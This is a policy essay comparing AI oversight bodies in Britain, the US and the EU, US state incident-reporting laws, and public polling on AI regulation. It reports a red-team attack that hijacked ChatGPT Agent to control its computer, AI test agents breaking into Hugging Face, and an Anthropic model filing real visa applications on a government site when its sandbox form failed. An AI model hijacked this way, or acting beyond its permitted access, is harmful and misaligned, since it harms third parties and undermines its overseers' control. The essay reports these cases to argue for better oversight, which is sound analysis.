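In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He narrowed the institute's mandate with an announcement, and a successor could widen it the same way. The department that runs the institute also promotes the British AI industry. The chairmen of the Deepwater Horizon commission criticised a similar arrangement in offshore drilling.

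The institute does its own research and also funds outside research. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million each. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, partly because OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The institute also tests OpenAI's models, so the contribution creates a conflict of interest. The conflict is mild because the money goes to outside researchers rather than to the testers' salaries, but officials who hope for another contribution have some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

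OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of flaws in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. The company had given the testers unusually deep access, including to versions of its models without the normal safeguards. A body with no legal powers can evidently do useful work when a developer wants its help.

Not every developer gives that help in time. *Time* magazine reported in August 2025 that Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. By then the institute could look for flaws but could not influence the decision to release. A legal right to early access would let the institute test models before release without giving it any power to block them.

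### The American centre

The US testing centre also began in 2023 as a "safety institute". The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". A September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use the new term in most official writing, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

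In 2025 the department gave the centre two kinds of work. The first was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The second was to defend American companies against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome, and to help the United States dominate international standards. This second task is a duty to promote the industry, though a milder one than the old Atomic Energy Commission had, because the centre does not issue licences.

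The centre's best-documented success came in the same year. OpenAI gave it early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use a computer on a person's behalf. The testers found two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the system's other defences would stop anyone from exploiting them, but the testers then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI itself. The attack worked about half the time, letting them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

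This episode supports giving inspectors their own researchers, because a checklist of known flaws would not have revealed the combined attack. But the account comes from OpenAI, and companies are more likely to publicise tests that end in a quick repair than those that end in a dispute.

#### Ten million dollars and no director

The centre has since weakened. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If each American specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

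The centre has also lost staff and leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. By August, according to the Associated Press, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Its request is some evidence that lack of capacity is a bigger problem than overreach, although a large company may also prefer one federal tester to many state regulators.

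The centre still gives some public advice. In October it helped the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency write ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. But the public can't learn from general advice whether a particular model is safe.

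Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

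Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Nobody has documented the White House changing a finding. The arrangement is still risky because outsiders cannot notice such a change if the centre publishes nothing.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

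On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, give the staff in charge of this enough authority, hire outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

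The signatories later agreed on deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. The companies would also "aim" to hold the board committee's first review by then. These deadlines make the promises easier to check, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, though the government would at least license the verifiers.

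Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the federal personnel office, and with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It is meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology and to protect and improve Americans' lives, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This is loosely a dual mandate, though Clayton appears to see no conflict between the two aims. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would expose the country to its adversaries.

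The force is a committee of officials who already run other agencies, and it seems to have no budget of its own. Its authority comes from the president rather than from a law. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, criticised the force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The president's science advisers will prepare a study covering threats to computer systems and infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and control over models. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to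 NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton told CNBC the FTC or the Justice Department would handle enforcement. The FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might sue a company that publicly signed the accord and then ignored it. But it could sue only after the company had broken its commitment, and neither agency has a general power to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

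### Europe's combined office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has more than 125 staff. It enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models that may pose "systemic" risks. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this group. That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

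The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the larger developer in the earlier hypothetical, with revenue of $70 billion, the maximum would be $2.1 billion. Developers can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

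The fines go into the EU's general budget, which in practice reduces what member states must contribute. The AI Office gains nothing from a large fine, so it lacks the incentive that Baicker and Jacobson found among American police. Its funding comes from the EU and does not depend on the developers it supervises.

The EU's AI Office has a broad mandate. It has one unit for safety and another for compliance, while others support research, help European companies use AI and look for socially useful applications. Its parent, the Commission, announced a €20 billion plan in February 2025 for "gigafactories", very large computing centres where Europeans could train frontier models. If a model trained at one of these centres had serious flaws, the Commission would have to decide whether to restrict something its own funding had made possible.

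Nobody can yet say whether this conflict has affected enforcement. By early December 2026, the office had held its full powers for only about four months. Most of the leading developers are American, so European officials have little industrial reason to be lenient with them, though they may fear a trade dispute with Washington. A dominant European developer would be a better test of the mandate.

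### What the states have divided up

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must register, publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They must also pay charges meant to cover the office's costs, similar to the fixed charge in the two-developer example. The attorney general, not the office, sues for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

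California divides the work among more agencies. Under SB 53, a 2025 law, developers report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general enforces the law. Another agency oversees planning for CalCompute, a proposed public computing centre for research that depends on funding from the legislature. The officials who receive incident reports will therefore not also allocate computing time. Of the arrangements described here, California's is closest to the middle position.

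SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require an audit. Illinois has added an audit requirement, which lets a small state office examine complicated systems without employing many specialists.

### Two incidents that tested the reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California already required developers to report critical incidents, but its officials said this one did not reach the legal threshold. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* explains that their rules do not require an independent investigation. The EU's power to impose fines began a few weeks after the breach.

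The Californian result follows from how the legislature defined an incident, with a threshold too high to cover warning signs. SB 53 covers loss of control over a model only when it causes death or injury, and its other categories are also narrow. A break-in at another company can reveal a serious failure of control without physically hurting anyone. California had an office to receive reports and a penalty for failing to file them, so a lack of money or of power to punish does not explain the gap.

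GovAI reports that the public learned of this year's incidents from researchers, government evaluators, developers and the companies that AI agents had breached. The investigations were voluntary and limited, and they produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered. A duty to investigate, with access to the developer's records and staff, would probably have helped more than a larger fine would have.

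The second episode is smaller but shows more about the White House's approach. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic itself discovered the problem and told the government.

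The Super Intelligence Force responded by declaring that developers must disclose incidents immediately, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) described as a mandate in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The force's leaders warned that the government would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the charter only proposes to examine whether the law should require companies to notify the government, and Michael is responsible for designing a reporting process. Until Congress or an agency with the necessary powers requires companies to report incidents, a company that stays quiet may not have broken any federal rule.

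Political pressure may still work. All the signatories want good relations with Washington, and Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Such pressure is quick but has no written limits, so an official could excuse a political ally's late report and threaten a critic for the same delay. A short reporting law would make the demand stronger and fairer.

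The voluntary practices that the testing centre helped to write offer a better definition than California's. They cover significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction and that break the operator's rules or controls, including unauthorised messages to outsiders. They also cover near-misses, where there was a foreseeable risk of an incident but none occurred. The Hugging Face breach would fit this definition, and the visa applications probably would too. Regulators would receive many more reports under such a rule, so they would need enough staff to pick out the serious ones.

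### Money, consent and independence

Research and testing helped both the British and American bodies find flaws that developers had missed. This is the clearest result from their short record, and it is a reason to give inspectors a mandate to do more than read documents. It does not show that an inspectorate needs a large research programme unconnected with testing.

The need for developers' consent has limited the testers more than any promotional duty has. Companies decide when to share a model and how much of it to reveal. They can also restrict the access of the private evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting, or stop using them. Promotional duties may have had effects that nobody can see, especially in the United States. In September 2025 the American centre published a critical comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the commerce secretary used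 it to warn against relying on foreign AI. The centre now publishes no evaluations, so nobody can compare how it treats American models.

The American centre needs a protected director and a duty to publish as much as it needs a bigger budget. Lack of money has mattered in Washington, but more money would not have prevented the government from firing a director within days, and a well-funded agency can still keep its findings secret.

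None of these bodies has clearly abused its power, but this is weak reassurance because most have no power to abuse and the EU's power is only a few months old. The arguments for limiting a stronger body still have to rest on theory and on evidence from older institutions.

### What experts have favoured

The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, studied the governance of AGI in 2024. It used a Delphi survey, in which participants can see other people's anonymous answers and revise their own. It asked them to judge the likely effectiveness of five models:

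- a body shared by governments, companies and other groups, which would use simpler AI systems to help enforce its rules;
- a new UN agency working with existing ones;
- decentralised development, in which nobody owns AGI;
- a few computing centres under international supervision, holding the most powerful AI chips;
- a UN agency with separate divisions for present-day AI and AGI.

The participants came largely through the organisation's own network, so their answers do not represent AI experts in general. The models also differ in several ways at once, so a single score cannot show why someone liked a model. Someone who liked the fourth might want inspectors to watch the chips or poorer countries to have access to them.

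In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 replied. Of those, 98% at least somewhat agreed that companies building AGI should test models for dangerous capabilities and have outsiders audit them. The questions were about what companies should do, so the answers don't show whether respondents wanted a regulator to require or carry out the audits.

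### What the public has said

Four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He does not name the poll, but the figures match a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, carried out between 25 April and 5 May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. In that survey, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI quickly even if that means fewer rules.

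The question combined safety with data security and did not cover who should write the rules. If the 80% consisted of three equal groups, worried about privacy, weapons and lost jobs respectively, each would be about 27% of the public. An inspectorate that dealt only with weapons could then disappoint most of the people who had supported "rules".

Gallup asked more specifically about testing, and 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to do it. "Independent experts" could mean government scientists, universities or private auditors.

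The best evidence of public support for a specific power comes from a British survey of 3,513 people, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted in late 2024 and published in March 2025. In it, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power. The survey question did not include any drawback, such as losing a useful service for 90 days, or specify how sure officials would need to be before acting.

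The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This suggests wide support for stopping some kinds of work, but the 64% includes both people who want a temporary halt and people who want a permanent ban. The two groups would disagree about the expiry clause in any law.

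Wiblin also reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but he doesn't give the sample or date. He sees signs, though not clear ones, that large majorities in Congress would support mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Both measures would mainly give the government information, so people who disagree about licensing could vote for them.

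These polls give much less evidence about support for the broader functions. A voter who wants dangerous models stopped may not want the same agency to pay for research, run computing centres or own half of OpenAI. A more useful poll would ask people to choose between two agencies with the same budget, one that spent it all on inspections and another that spent a third of it on public research.
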